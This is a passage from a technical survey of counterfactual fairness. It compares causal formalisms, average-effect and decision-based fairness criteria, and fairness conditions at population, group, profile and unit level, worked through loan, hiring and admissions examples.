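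De Lara adds that although the two formalisms are equivalent, two models of the same data can disagree. Consistency connects Ŷ_1 to the data only for people who are actually in group 1. An analyst could set Ŷ_1 = 0 for Mara and everyone else in group 0 without contradicting any file, although the loan equations give Mara a 1. For any structural model, De Lara constructs a potential-outcome model that fits the same observations but disagrees with it. Identifying Ŷ_1 with the result of replacing the equation for A is therefore a choice. In one of De Lara's examples, two analysts of the same hiring data find different effects of gender because only one of them lets work experience change with gender.

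De Lara distinguishes three levels of agreement between two analysts' models. At the strongest, the models give almost every person the same potential outcomes, A and X. At the next, they give only the same joint distribution of all the potential outcomes with A and X. At the weakest, they give only the same joint distribution of each potential outcome, taken separately, with A and X. The weakest level is enough for the analysts to agree on whether Definition 5 holds, because the definition compares the distributions of Ŷ_a and Ŷ_a' and does not depend on their joint distribution. For a predictor that involves chance, the almost-sure version of fairness also depends on that joint distribution.

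De Lara reports that Markus argued in 2021 that the frameworks are weakly but not strongly equivalent. On this view, one can write Pearl's theory in Rubin's notation, but that does not make the two the same theory. The objection seems right for fairness, where people can use the same symbol Ŷ_1 for different hypothetical changes. It does not affect the translation of Definition 5, because Silva defines the potential outcomes as the structural ones.

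Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, give the actual and counterfactual worlds separate sets of possible events and put one probability measure over both. The measure determines how much the worlds share, from nothing (independence) to everything (synchronisation), whereas in a structural model they always share all their background values. They show that this framework strictly generalises both structural causal models and potential outcomes. It also covers counterfactuals without an intervention. For example, a student skipped a revision class and failed, and we ask whether the student would have passed if we had observed them attending, rather than forced them to attend. Work on counterfactual fairness has mostly used counterfactuals with an intervention.

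### Fairness on average

Researchers who start from potential outcomes have often defined fairness through averages, because averages are what their statistical methods estimate. Khademi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, noted that most causal definitions concerned individuals and proposed two for groups. A decision rule is fair on average causal effect (FACE) if

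E[Ŷ_a − Ŷ_a'] = 0

over the whole population. It is fair on average causal effect on the treated (FACT) if

E[Ŷ_a − Ŷ_a' | A = a] = 0,

where the average covers only people whose actual attribute is a. "Treated" is a word from medical trials and here means belonging to the group in question, for example women.

Structural modellers already had names for both quantities. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) matches FACE to the expected total causal effect and FACT to the expected effect of treatment on the treated. Makhlouf and colleagues make the same match and illustrate it with invented data on 24 job applicants, for whom they supply both potential decisions:

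| Applicants | Hired as women | Hired as men | Average effect of being a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 women | 5 | 4 | 1/12 |
| 12 men | 7 | 5 | 1/6 |
| All 24 | 12 | 9 | 1/8 |

The employer actually hired five women and five men, so demographic parity holds. FACE and FACT both fail because both averages favour women. However, one woman was rejected but would have got the job as a man. Two other women got jobs they would not have got as men, which outweighs her loss in the average.

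With real data, one potential decision per person is missing. Khademi and colleagues estimate FACE by weighting. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share among people with the same features. A woman whose features are rare among women therefore gets more weight. After weighting, the groups have the same mix of features, and a regression of the outcome on A estimates the average effect. They estimate FACT by matching. To estimate what a woman would have earned as a man, they use the salary of the man whose recorded features are closest to hers.

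They applied both methods to American census data on income, with gender as the attribute, and to data on New York police stops, with race as the attribute. The findings often agreed with other studies, though FACT could lead to a different conclusion from FACE.

These estimates depend on conditional ignorability and on a clear account of what changes with the attribute. Khademi and colleagues describe matching as comparing people who differ in gender but share all other attributes. If the lender's auditor matched Mara with someone from group 1 who also scored 3, the lender would have refused both, and the match would suggest that group makes no difference to her. The loan equations imply that it does, because her score would have been 5 in group 1. In the artificial data Khademi and colleagues used to test their method, five features influence the protected attribute and the attribute influences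 nothing. That arrangement suits matching, but race and sex usually come before the features a lender or employer sees.

Khademi and colleagues also consider it trivial that the attribute comes in only one form, and Makhlouf and colleagues say that this is typically so for intrinsic attributes. This is doubtful for race, for the reasons given earlier. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, mention the narrower alternative of changing only the race that a decision-maker perceives, for instance by putting a different name on a job application. This change is easy to make, but it leaves out any earlier effect of race on the applicant's education.

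Some authors use "counterfactual fairness" to mean an averaged condition. Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, write it as P(Ŷ_a = 1) = P(Ŷ_a' = 1), without conditioning on anything. For a yes-or-no decision, the mean is the probability of a yes, so this condition is the same as FACE. The second lender, whose decisions all depended on the applicant's group, would satisfy it. Imai and Jiang note that one can also state the criterion for each individual. Nilforoshan and colleagues also compare averages, but among people with the same x and a, which for a yes-or-no decision is equivalent to Definition 5.

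### Changing the decision instead of the attribute

Potential outcomes also allow counterfactuals in which the decision changes and the person stays the same. For example, a college can ask whether a rejected applicant would have graduated if admitted. Holland's objection to treating race as a cause does not apply here, because a college can admit an applicant.

Child-welfare agencies use risk scores to decide which hotline calls to investigate. Past investigations prevented some harm, so families whom the agency helped look safe in the records, and a score trained on those records underestimates the risk for similar families. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020) therefore predict what would happen without an investigation. They used more than 30,000 calls from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. With half of the calls selected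 for investigation, the standard score would have screened out nearly half of the cases in which a child was later placed outside the home, while the new score would have selected 73% of these cases.

The same problem distorts comparisons between groups. In another of their examples, teachers use a perfect forecast of who will fail an exam without tutoring. Tutoring clashes with the girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and everyone who is tutored passes. Some boys who were predicted to fail therefore pass, and an analyst who looks only at the results finds more false alarms among boys than among girls. The forecast was correct, and the apparent false alarms come from the tutoring.

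Nilforoshan and colleagues divide causal definitions of fairness into two families. One limits the effect of the attribute on decisions, and counterfactual fairness belongs there. The other compares groups by what would happen under different decisions. To describe the second family, let Ŷ = 1 mean admission, and write Y(1) and Y(0) for whether an applicant would graduate if admitted or if rejected. The parentheses refer to the decision, while subscripts continue to refer to A. Nilforoshan and colleagues give three main definitions:

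- Counterfactual predictive parity requires that, among rejected applicants, the share who would have graduated if admitted be the same in every group. In symbols, P(Y(1) = 1 | Ŷ = 0, A = a) does not depend on a.
- Counterfactual equalized odds requires equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. P(Ŷ = 1 | Y(1) = y, A = a) does not depend on a, for either value of y.
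- Principal fairness requires equal admission rates among applicants who share both potential outcomes. P(Ŷ = 1 | Y(0) = y, Y(1) = y', A = a) does not depend on a.

The potential outcome used in equalized odds depends on the application. Coston and colleagues use the outcome without an intervention because an agency wants to know that risk, while a college is more interested in what would happen after admission.

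Imai and Jiang, who proposed principal fairness, explain it with a judge who detains or releases people awaiting trial. Two potential outcomes, a new crime if detained and a new crime if released, divide the arrestees into four types. Their numerical example has two groups of 500:

| Would commit a new crime | Detained in the first group | Detained in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Whether detained or released | 120 of 150 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
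| Only if released | 70 of 140 (50%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
| Only if detained | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| In neither case | 30 of 150 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

The judge detains each type at the same rate in both groups, so principal fairness holds. Counterfactual equalized odds, which compares people who would have the same outcome if released, fails. Of the people who would commit a crime if released, the judge detains 190 of 290 in the first group (66%) and 160 of 260 in the second (62%). The rates differ because the first group has a larger share of people who would commit a crime whether or not they are detained, and the judge detains that type most often.

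Nobody can observe a person's type directly. Imai and Jiang estimate the share of people in each type by assuming that detention never causes a crime and that the recorded features include everything the judge used. They acknowledge that principal fairness cannot be defined for an individual, so it offers no guarantee to any particular arrestee.

Coston and colleagues also object that changing the attribute can hide a need that discrimination created. For example, a girl may be likely to fail because parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. A predictor that treats her as if she had always been a boy may conclude that she doesn't need a tutor. This objection is strong when a high-risk score leads to help. If the score leads to a refusal instead, as with a loan, ignoring the harm done by discrimination favours the applicant, though they may later have trouble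 repaying.

### Neither family implies the other

A small example separates the two families. Let V be a fair coin, independent of A and unaffected by it, and suppose that an applicant would succeed if admitted exactly when V and A differ, so Y(1) = V xor A. For instance, a college might teach group 0 in lectures and group 1 in seminars, where V = 1 means that a student learns only from lectures and V = 0 only from seminars. The college knows V and A and considers two rules.

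| A | V | Would succeed if admitted | Decision under "admit if V = 1" | Decision under "admit those who would succeed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | reject | reject |
| 0 | 1 | yes | admit | admit |
| 1 | 0 | yes | reject | admit |
| 1 | 1 | no | admit | reject |

Admitting applicants based on V is counterfactually fair. Changing an applicant's group does not change V, so Ŷ_0 = Ŷ_1 for every applicant. But among applicants who would succeed, the college admits everyone from group 0 and nobody from group 1, which is the largest possible violation of counterfactual equalized odds.

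If the college instead admits every applicant in both groups who would succeed and no one who would not, counterfactual equalized odds holds. But counterfactual fairness fails for every applicant, because changing an applicant's group while keeping V fixed always reverses the decision.

We reach the same verdicts under the other two decision-based criteria, principal fairness and predictive parity, if we also assume that no rejected applicant would graduate elsewhere. Principal fairness is then equivalent to counterfactual equalized odds. For predictive parity, the rule based on V rejects only group 0 members who would fail and only group 1 members who would succeed. The rule based on success rejects only people who would fail, whichever group they belong to.

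The example does not separate the decision-based criteria from the averaged ones. When the college admits those who would succeed, it admits half the applicants under either setting of A, so FACE and FACT hold even though every decision would change. Imai and Jiang give an example that also covers FACE. A score X is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a person with score X belongs to group 1 with probability X. The four types of potential outcome occur in the same proportions in both groups and at every score.

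Suppose first that the rule requires a score of 0.8 from group 1 but only 0.4 from group 0. Group 1 has higher scores, and within every type 36% of each group pass, so the rule satisfies principal fairness. However, 20% would pass if everyone were in group 1, compared with 60% if everyone were in group 0, so the rule violates FACE. It also violates Definition 5, because anyone with a score between 0.4 and 0.8 would get a different decision in the other group. A single threshold of 0.4 for both groups satisfies Definition 5, since A affects neither the score nor the rule. But it violates principal fairness, because within every type 84% of group 1 and 36% of group 0 pass.

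The conflicts in the two examples have different sources, so avoiding one source does not guarantee that the criteria agree. In the xor example, A affects who would succeed. If success depended on V alone, admitting on V would satisfy both families. In Imai and Jiang's example, the types are unrelated to A, and the conflict arises because high scorers are sorted into group 1.

A rule can satisfy both families at once. Nilforoshan and colleagues point out that a lottery satisfies counterfactual fairness, counterfactual equalized odds and principal fairness, though a college that wants its students to graduate would be unlikely to choose one. They also prove that, in almost all cases, enforcing either family leads to admissions policies that are worse than some available alternative for everyone who values both graduation and diversity. By pursuing those two goals directly, a college could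 have more graduates and a more diverse class.

If only a policy's effects matter, that result is a strong reason not to use the definitions to design one. It is a weaker reason for an applicant who objects to losing a place because of her group. She objects to the reason for the decision, and would still have that objection even if the policy produced more graduates.

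## Levels of granularity, from the population to the single person

The second lender in the loan example approves half of all applicants under either setting of A, yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision in the other group. Ŷ_0 and Ŷ_1 therefore have the same average over the population but differ for every person. Between these extremes, we can compare them among people who share some information, such as their group or credit score. The amount of information we condition on is the granularity of the comparison, and each choice gives a different version of counterfactual fairness.

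### Four conditions

Let a and a' be any two values of A.

- Population level: P(Ŷ_a = y) = P(Ŷ_a' = y).
- Group level: P(Ŷ_a = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ_a' = y | A = a).
- Profile level: P(Ŷ_a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_a' = y | X = x, A = a).
- Unit level: P(Ŷ_a = Ŷ_a') = 1.

Each condition must hold for every prediction y, every choice of a and a', and every profile that occurs. The profile-level condition is Definition 5, the standard definition of counterfactual fairness. The first three conditions require equality in distribution, while the unit-level condition requires almost-sure equality.

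In the supplement to their paper, Kusner and colleagues write a stricter version of their definition inside each profile:

P(Ŷ_a = Ŷ_a' | X = x, A = a) = 1.

De Lara calls this strong counterfactual fairness. It is equivalent to the unit-level condition, since two predictions agree for everybody exactly when they agree for everybody in each profile. In an infinite population, "everybody" means everybody except possibly a set of people with total probability zero, but a finite list of applicants has no such exceptions.

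The second lender meets the population-level and group-level conditions because U has the same distribution in both groups. It fails the profile-level condition because an applicant from group 0 with a score of 3 gets a loan, but the same applicant would have scored 5 and been refused if they had been in group 1.

### Why each level implies the coarser ones

The unit-level condition, that Ŷ_a = Ŷ_a' for everyone, implies the profile-level condition. If it holds, the people in any profile with Ŷ_a = y are the same people as those with Ŷ_a' = y, so the two shares are equal.

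To get from profiles to groups, we average over the features:

Among people with A = a, the probability that the prediction would be y if A were set to a' is the average of that probability across the subgroups X = x, weighted by each subgroup's share of the people with A = a:

P(Ŷ_a' = y | A = a) = Σ_x P(Ŷ_a' = y | X = x, A = a) · P(X = x | A = a).

The same formula holds with Ŷ_a in place of Ŷ_a'. The weights P(X = x | A = a) stay the same because x is the score people actually have, whichever potential prediction we consider. So if the terms are equal for every x, the sums are equal.

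The step from groups to the population is another average:

P(Ŷ_a' = y) = Σ_b P(Ŷ_a' = y | A = b) · P(A = b).

With three or more groups, this step also requires comparing, say, Ŷ_1 with Ŷ_2 among people in group 0. The group-level condition makes both match Ŷ_0 in that group, so they match each other.

The sum runs over all groups, so the group-level condition must hold in every one of them. Take the sorted applicants, with U = 1 or 2 in group 0 and U = 3 or 4 in group 1, and suppose the lender raises its threshold to 5. Applicants in group 0 would be refused under either value of A, since they would score only 3 or 4 in group 1. An auditor who checked only group 0 would therefore find no unfairness at any level. But everyone in group 1 gets a loan and would be refused one in group 0. Half the whole population would get a loan under A = 1, and nobody would under A = 0.

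All of these steps follow one rule. Let W be any information about a person, and let W' be coarser information that W determines. The probability of Ŷ_a = y given W' is an average of its probabilities given W, with the same weights for every a. So if Ŷ_0 and Ŷ_1 have the same distribution given W, they also have the same distribution given W'. The population level uses no information, the group level uses A, and the profile level uses A and X. The unit level also fits if W determines both Ŷ_0 and Ŷ_1, because each then has only one possible value given W, and equal distributions mean equal values.

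Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, arrange a large family of fairness measures by the same principle. They call one measure more powerful than another if, in every model they consider, a zero on the more powerful measure guarantees a zero on the other. Their ordering runs from the whole population, through people who share A and people who share further observed variables, down to a single unit. For the total effect of A, every measure in the ordering has the form

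Σ_u [Ŷ_1(u) − Ŷ_0(u)] · P(u | W = w),

where u is a value of the background variables. The differences in brackets stay the same throughout, and only the weights change. For the first lender, equal weights give the average effect of 1/2, while Mara's profile puts all the weight on U = 3 and gives 1.

The rule applies to two conditions only when one set of information determines the other. In general, equality within each age doesn't imply equality within each gender, or the reverse. Plečko and Bareinboim identify an exception, in which gender doesn't affect age and, among people of the same age, gender is independent of the potential predictions. P(Ŷ_a = y | age) is then the same for men and women of that age. Equality within each age therefore gives equality within each combination of age and gender, and averaging over ages gives equality within each gender.

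The rule also means that unfairness at a coarse level must appear somewhere at every finer level, though not necessarily everywhere. In another of their examples, a company gives men a ten-percentage-point advantage in the chance of being hired, except among the most highly educated applicants, where gender makes no difference. The average effect is about nine percentage points. The company can truthfully tell a court that it does not discriminate against highly educated women, but it still discriminates against the other women who applied.

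### Three coin examples in which the converse fails

None of the implications holds in reverse. In each of the following cases, A is a fair coin flip, so half the people belong to each group.

| Case | Ŷ_0 and Ŷ_1 | Population | Group | Profile | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 0 and 1 for people in group 0; 1 and 0 for people in group 1 | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| (b) | X_0 and X_1, two fair coins that always land opposite | holds | holds | fails | fails |
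| (c) | V and 1 − V, where V is a hidden fair coin | holds | holds | holds | fails |

In case (a), a single toss determines both a person's group and their potential predictions. Ŷ_0 is 1 for everyone in group 1 and 0 for everyone in group 0, and Ŷ_1 is the reverse. Each group is half the population, so Ŷ_0 and Ŷ_1 have the same distribution over the whole population. Within each group, however, the lender refuses everyone, and changing A would turn every refusal into an approval.

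This case requires ignorability to fail. If A were independent of the potential predictions, P(Ŷ_a = y | A = b) would equal P(Ŷ_a = y) for every group b, and the group-level and population-level conditions would be the same. People's backgrounds also differ between the groups in the sorted loan example.

Plečko and Bareinboim motivate their ordering with a hiring example, which is a less extreme version of case (a). A startup gives younger men and older women a 20-point advantage in the chance of being hired. Half the applicants are young, so the advantages cancel and the average effect of gender over all applicants is zero. But the women tend to be younger than the men. Among women, being a man would raise the chance of being hired by between three and four points on average, because the young women who would gain outnumber the older women who would lose. Among applicants of the same age,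 the difference is 20 points. The same hiring rule therefore looks fair, slightly unfair or very unfair depending on the granularity.

Kusner and colleagues rejected the population-level condition as a definition of fairness because it allows strong discrimination against half the population as long as equally strong discrimination in favour of the other half balances it. They argue that saying no such balancing is happening in a particular case is itself a counterfactual claim, so it needs the same kind of assumptions that the population-level condition was supposed to avoid.

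In case (b), the prediction simply repeats a feature, Ŷ = X. The potential features X_0 and X_1 are fair coins, and A is independent of the pair. Within each group, both potential predictions equal 1 half the time, so the group-level condition holds however the two coins are related. The profile-level condition depends on that relation. Take people in group 0 with X = 0, whose actual prediction is 0:

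| How X_0 and X_1 are related | Probability that Ŷ_1 = 0 for these people | Profile level |
|---|---|---|
| Always equal | 1 | holds |
| Independent | 1/2 | fails |
| Always opposite | 0 | fails |

All three relations produce the same data, in which A and X look like two independent coin flips. The pairing of X_0 and X_1 is a cross-world quantity, and the group-level condition doesn't restrict it.

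In Silva's continuous version, X_0 and X_1 are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and A is independent of the pair. The predictor standardises each score within the person's group, so both Ŷ_0 and Ŷ_1 have a standard normal distribution in each group. Someone in group 0 who scores two standard deviations above the group's mean has Ŷ = 2. Given this person's profile, the counterfactual prediction Ŷ_1 is normal with mean 2ρ and variance 1 − ρ². If ρ = 0.8, the mean is 1.6 and the standard deviation is 0.6. Ŷ_1 is certain to equal 2 only if ρ = 1, which means that people keep their exact rank when their group changes.

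An example of case (c) is a lender who tosses a coin for each applicant. After heads, the lender approves the applicant only if they belong to group 0, and after tails only if they belong to group 1. The toss is independent of A and X, and only the lender sees it. Every applicant has a one-half chance of a loan, whatever their profile and whichever value we give to A, so the profile-level condition holds. But for any given toss, changing the applicant's group reverses the decision. Fawkes and Evans use this example to prove that equality in law does not generally imply almost-sure equality, however many unrelated variables we condition on.

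An applicant who learns only the odds has little reason to complain. But if the lender tells an applicant from group 0 that the coin landed tails, she knows that she lost the loan because of her group. Once we also condition on V, the result of the toss, the two potential predictions no longer have the same distribution.

### How many decisions can flip

Equality in distribution limits how many people's predictions can change. Fawkes and Evans work this out for yes-or-no variables by dividing people into four types: those who would get a yes under both settings of A, under neither, only under A = 1, or only under A = 0.

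Suppose that a share p would get a yes under either setting taken separately. The shares of the two types whose decision depends on A must then be equal, since otherwise the two approval rates would differ. Call each of these shares q. The decision changes for a share 2q of the people and stays the same for 1 − 2q. The people who would get a yes only under A = 1 are all among those approved under A = 1, so q is at most p. The people who would get a yes only under A = 0 are all among those refused under A = 1, so q is also at most 1 − p. It follows that

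|1 − 2p| ≤ P(Ŷ_0 = Ŷ_1) ≤ 1.

At p = 1/2, the lower bound is zero, and the coin in case (c) reaches it. If a lender approves 90% of people under either setting, at least 80% would get the same decision under both. At p = 0 or p = 1, the lower bound is 1, so if the distributions are equal, nobody's decision changes. The bounds apply within a group or a profile as well as over the whole population, and many predictors give every profile either p = 0 or p = 1.

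### When equal distributions force equal values

If the predictor is a fixed rule, Ŷ = f(X, A), with no randomness and no other inputs, then the profile-level and unit-level conditions are equivalent. Credit scores are usually rules of this kind, as are the predictors that Guldogan and colleagues study. We already know that the unit-level condition implies the profile-level one. Proving the converse takes four steps.

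1. Everyone in the profile X = x, A = a receives the same prediction, f(x, a). Call it c.
2. By the consistency rule, Ŷ_a = c for all of them.
3. The profile-level condition requires Ŷ_a' to have the same distribution as Ŷ_a within the profile. Since Ŷ_a always equals c, Ŷ_a' must equal c with probability one.
4. Ŷ_a and Ŷ_a' therefore agree with probability one in this profile. The same argument applies to every profile, so they agree with probability one over the whole population.

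The proof doesn't assume ignorability or any particular structural equations. It also doesn't require knowing how X_0 and X_1 are paired, though we would need to know that to check whether the profile-level condition holds.

Fawkes and Evans derive the result from a more general lemma that equality in law implies almost-sure equality if the condition includes the variable being compared. The lemma applies to a fixed rule because conditioning on all its inputs also fixes its output. The result connects counterfactual fairness with counterfactual invariance, which Veitch and colleagues proposed in 2021 for problems such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, where changing an actor's name should not change the prediction. Veitch and colleagues required almost-sure equality, whereas Kusner and colleagues required equality in law, but for fixed rules the two definitions are the same.

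*Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) pairs each actual profile (x, a) with one or more counterfactual profiles (x', a') that the same person might have had. A fixed rule is counterfactually fair exactly when f(x, a) = f(x', a') for almost every such pair. For discrete features, this depends only on which pairs are possible, not on how probable they are. The rule is therefore unfair even if only one in a thousand applicants with a given profile would have received a different prediction.

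In the loan model, every score has a single counterpart, two points higher or lower, so the auditor can test a rule by comparing its decisions on the two scores, without knowing how U is distributed. If A is also ignorable, checking from group 0 to group 1 is enough, because the check in the other direction uses the same pairs. The sorted applicants require both checks. Their pairs are (1, 3) and (2, 4) starting from group 0, and (5, 3) and (6, 4) starting from group 1. The threshold of 5 gives both scores in a pair the same decision only for the pairs that start in group 0.

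Plečko and Bareinboim point out that the profile-level comparison averages the differences Ŷ_a(u) − Ŷ_a'(u) over everyone in a profile, so differences in opposite directions might cancel. They cannot cancel under a fixed yes-or-no rule, because it gives everyone in the profile the same decision. If that decision is a refusal, changing a person's group can only leave them refused or get them approved. All nonzero differences therefore have the same sign, and their average is zero only if every difference is zero.

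This argument fails for numerical predictions if we compare only the means. Suppose everyone in a profile has a predicted grade of 3, but if they had belonged to the other group, half would have a predicted grade of 2 and half a 4. The mean is 3 in both cases, although everyone's prediction changes. Definition 5 detects this unfairness because it compares whole distributions, while a test based on average effects would miss it even at the profile level.

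### Where the gap reopens

The proof requires a deterministic prediction rule, conditioning on A and all the rule's inputs, and the consistency assumption. It also concerns the prediction Ŷ, not the outcome Y. If any of these changes, the two levels can differ again.

Kusner and colleagues had random predictors in mind when they stated the stricter version. Suppose that a predictor is fair except that it adds a small random number to each prediction, drawn separately for each value of A. If the random number is continuous, the two draws have zero probability of being equal, so the predictor violates the stricter definition for everybody while still satisfying the standard one. Kusner and colleagues doubted that such independent noise would be unfair and found the stricter version less elegant, so they kept equality in distribution.

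Their choice of equality in law seems reasonable for harmless noise, but it also admits the lender in case (c), who uses the coin against one group or the other. We can distinguish the two by recording the random draw in the applicant's file. The prediction is then a fixed function of x, a and the draw, so the equivalence holds again if we include the draw in the profile. The lender in case (c) fails this test, while a lender who approves everyone whose coin lands heads, regardless of group, passes it.

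Generali Lince and colleagues use fixed rules and condition on both A and X, but they redraw chance events even in the actual world, which removes consistency from the proof. Suppose a student's homework gets a 4 after a quiet evening and a 2 after a noisy one, both evenings are equally likely in either group, and the predictor reports the homework mark. The student actually had a quiet evening. Under the standard definition, the prediction under the actual value of A is certainly 4. Under the redrawing approach, the prediction is 2 or 4 with equal probability under either value of A, so the predictor is fair in law. If we instead kept the evening quiet in both worlds, the predictor would be fair at the unit level too. If we kept it quiet in the actual world and redrew it only in the counterfactual one, the predictor would be unfair at both levels.

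A predictor can also depend on background variables that x and a do not determine. In a remark in their supplement, Kusner and colleagues state that if Ŷ is a deterministic function of U and X, as in FairLearning, the standard and stricter definitions are the same. Case (c) is almost a counterexample, but its prediction is a deterministic function of the hidden coin V and of A, rather than of U and X. We can fix this by adding a feature X that always equals A, such as which side of a fully segregated town a person lives on. Let U contain V, and let the prediction be V if X = 0 and 1 − V if X = 1.

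Knowing a person's X and A gives no information about V, so both potential predictions equal 1 with probability one half in every profile, and the standard definition holds. But the prediction changes for everybody, so the stricter definition fails. The remark is therefore false as a general statement. Kusner and colleagues support it by noting that the source of randomness, U, is the same in all the counterfactual worlds. That is also true here, since the coin has landed the same way in both worlds, but the predictor uses the result in opposite ways.

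The remark is correct for the predictors that FairLearning trains. Their inputs are U and features that A doesn't affect, so they give each person the same value in both worlds and satisfy both definitions. The average that FairLearning finally outputs is a fixed function of x and a, so it either satisfies both definitions or violates both.

A real lender would need some way to obtain a background variable before using it. If the lender infers it exactly from the file, x and a determine it. If the lender observes it separately, such as in an interview, it is another feature and belongs in X. If the lender draws it at random, the predictor is randomised. The gap is therefore more likely to matter to an outside auditor, who may not see everything the lender sees.

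At the college that admits exactly the students who would succeed, an auditor whose files contain A and V, the student's way of learning, finds that every student would have received the opposite decision in the other group. An auditor whose files contain only A finds a one-half chance of admission under either setting of A, and therefore no unfairness. By the general rule, adding information to the files cannot remove a finding of unfairness. An auditor with incomplete files can therefore trust a finding of unfairness more than a finding of fairness, assuming the causal model is right.

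*Towards counterfactual fairness through auxiliary variables* (2024) avoids this mismatch by writing the predictor as f(O) and conditioning on O = o, so the condition always includes everything the predictor uses. The equivalence then holds if O also includes A. Conditioning on the inputs alone isn't enough, even for a predictor that ignores A. In case (b), half of the people with X = 0 belong to group 0 and have X_0 = 0 and X_1 = 1, while the other half belong to group 1 and have X_0 = 1 and X_1 = 0. Ŷ_0 and Ŷ_1 each equal 1 for half of these people, so a comparison that conditions only on X shows no difference, although changing A would change everyone's prediction. Fawkes and Evans added the actual value of the attribute to an earlier definition of invariance in law, so that the definition would concern what would have happened to people given the value they really had.

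The gap between the profile level and the individual level also returns when we apply the definition to the outcome Y, because an applicant's score and group do not determine whether they will repay. Within one profile, half the people might repay only if they were in group 0 and the other half only if they were in group 1. The distributions of Y_0 and Y_1 would match, yet A would affect whether each of them repays. Profile-level counterfactual fairness is therefore a weaker finding for a real outcome than for a credit score.

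We can close the gap by adding the actual result to the condition. Kusner and colleagues discuss the quantity

P(Ŷ_a' ≠ y | X = x, A = a, Ŷ = y),

which they call the probability of sufficiency. It is the probability that a person who received the prediction y would have received a different one under a'. If it is zero for every profile and every prediction that occurs, then averaging over the predictions shows that nobody's prediction would change, which is the unit-level condition. In case (c), the quantity is 1 for everybody. For a fixed rule, adding Ŷ = y to the condition makes no difference, because x and a already determine the prediction.

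### Agreement between models

De Lara distinguishes three levels of agreement between causal models: almost-sure equivalence (the same potential predictions for almost every person), cross-outcome equivalence (the same joint distribution of potential predictions) and single-outcome equivalence (the same joint distribution of each potential prediction, taken separately, with A and X). These levels compare one model with another, while the four fairness conditions compare Ŷ_0 with Ŷ_1 inside one model, so the two orderings are different even though they may look alike.

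If two models are single-outcome equivalent, the population-level condition, the group-level condition and Definition 5 each hold in both models or in neither. For the unit-level condition, this generally requires the models to be cross-outcome equivalent. De Lara therefore places the standard definition at the single-outcome level and the strong definition at the cross-outcome level. For a fixed rule f(X, A), the two definitions coincide, so single-outcome equivalence is enough for both.

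No fairness condition here requires almost-sure equivalence. Suppose a lender refuses two applicants with identical files after a random draw. In one model, only the first applicant would have received the loan had they belonged to the other group, and in another, only the second would have. The models imply the same amount of unfairness but differ on which applicant it affected. This difference cannot arise if the lender is fair at the unit level, because both potential predictions then equal the actual one, which is in the file.

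The single-outcome level is more demanding than its name may suggest. For people in group 0, the actual feature X is X_0, while Ŷ_1 belongs to the world in which A = 1, so their joint distribution is a cross-world quantity whenever A affects X. In case (b), where Ŷ = X, it is the joint distribution of X_0 and X_1 in that group. The three ways of relating the two coins therefore give models that are not even single-outcome equivalent, although all three fit the same data.

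## Is the standard definition about individuals or about groups?

The standard definition compares people who share a profile, which is one level coarser than the individual. Kusner and colleagues nevertheless call it an individual-level definition. Plečko and Bareinboim object that a profile is a set of people and that the definition only constrains an average over them. Silva replies that counterfactual fairness is still an individual notion.

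The disagreement is mostly about what makes a comparison individual. A comparison can cover the same people in both worlds, or it can also match each person with themselves. Suppose two applicants have identical files, and the first would get a loan only in group 0 and the second only in group 1. The lender grants one loan whether both are set to group 0 or both to group 1, so the pair's results are the same overall even though each person's decision changes. Definition 5 makes only the first kind of comparison. It is equivalent to a person-by-person comparison when x and a determine the prediction, because equal distributions then imply equal predictions for each person.

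### The comparison that both sides reject

Kusner and colleagues explain "individual-level" by contrasting their definition with a comparison between different people who happen to have the same features:

E[Ŷ | do(A = a), X = x] − E[Ŷ | do(A = a'), X = x].

To compute the first term, we set everyone's A to a, update the features accordingly, select the people whose score is now x, and average their predictions. We compute the second term the same way, using a' instead of a. In the supplement to their paper, Kusner and colleagues give an example where X = A + U and Ŷ = λU, with λ not zero.

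1. If everyone has A = a, the people with a score of x are those with U = x − a. Their prediction is λ(x − a).
2. If everyone has A = a', the people with a score of x are those with U = x − a'. Their prediction is λ(x − a').
3. The difference is λ(x − a) − λ(x − a') = λ(a' − a).

The paper has the opposite sign, λ(a − a'), which does not affect the argument. The result is not zero, but nobody's prediction changes, because λU does not involve A.

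Silva likewise objects that a person whose features depend on A will generally not have X = x in both worlds, so the difference between the two terms is not a causal effect in the usual sense. Each term is still useful by itself. For example, a doctor who started a treatment last month and now has a test result needs a forecast of the first kind.

The subtraction can also miss a real effect. The first lender's rule uses only the score, so at any fixed score it gives the same decision under either setting, and the difference is zero. Yet Mara would have got the loan had she been in group 1. The next table uses the loan equations, with half the applicants in each group, to compare A = 1 with A = 0 at a score of 3 for two predictors, one that reports U itself and one that is the lender's rule.

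| Whose predictions we average | Predictor reports U | Loan if the score is at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| People who would score 3 under A = 1, minus people who would score 3 under A = 0 | 1 − 3 = −2 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Everyone who actually scored 3, under both settings | 0 | 1/2 |
| Everyone in group 0 who actually scored 3, under both settings | 0 | 1 |

Comparing different people gives the wrong result for both predictors. Following everyone who actually scored 3 correctly shows that the fair predictor is fair and the lender's is unfair, but it combines people like Mara with members of group 1 whom the lender would refuse either way. Restricting the comparison to group 0 gives the effect for Mara herself.

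Silva criticises the do-expression for comparing different people, and equates it with E[Ŷ_a | x] − E[Ŷ_a' | x]. If x is the score people actually have, that equation is wrong in general because, as De Lara points out, the do-expression uses the score after the intervention. In the example with Ŷ = λU, the do-expression gives λ(a' − a), while the other side is zero. The two sides agree when A has no effect on X, since X_a is then the same as X. The error doesn't weaken the case against the do-expression, but a reader who took the equation literally would also reject the comparison among everyone who actually scored 3, which does follow the same people between worlds.

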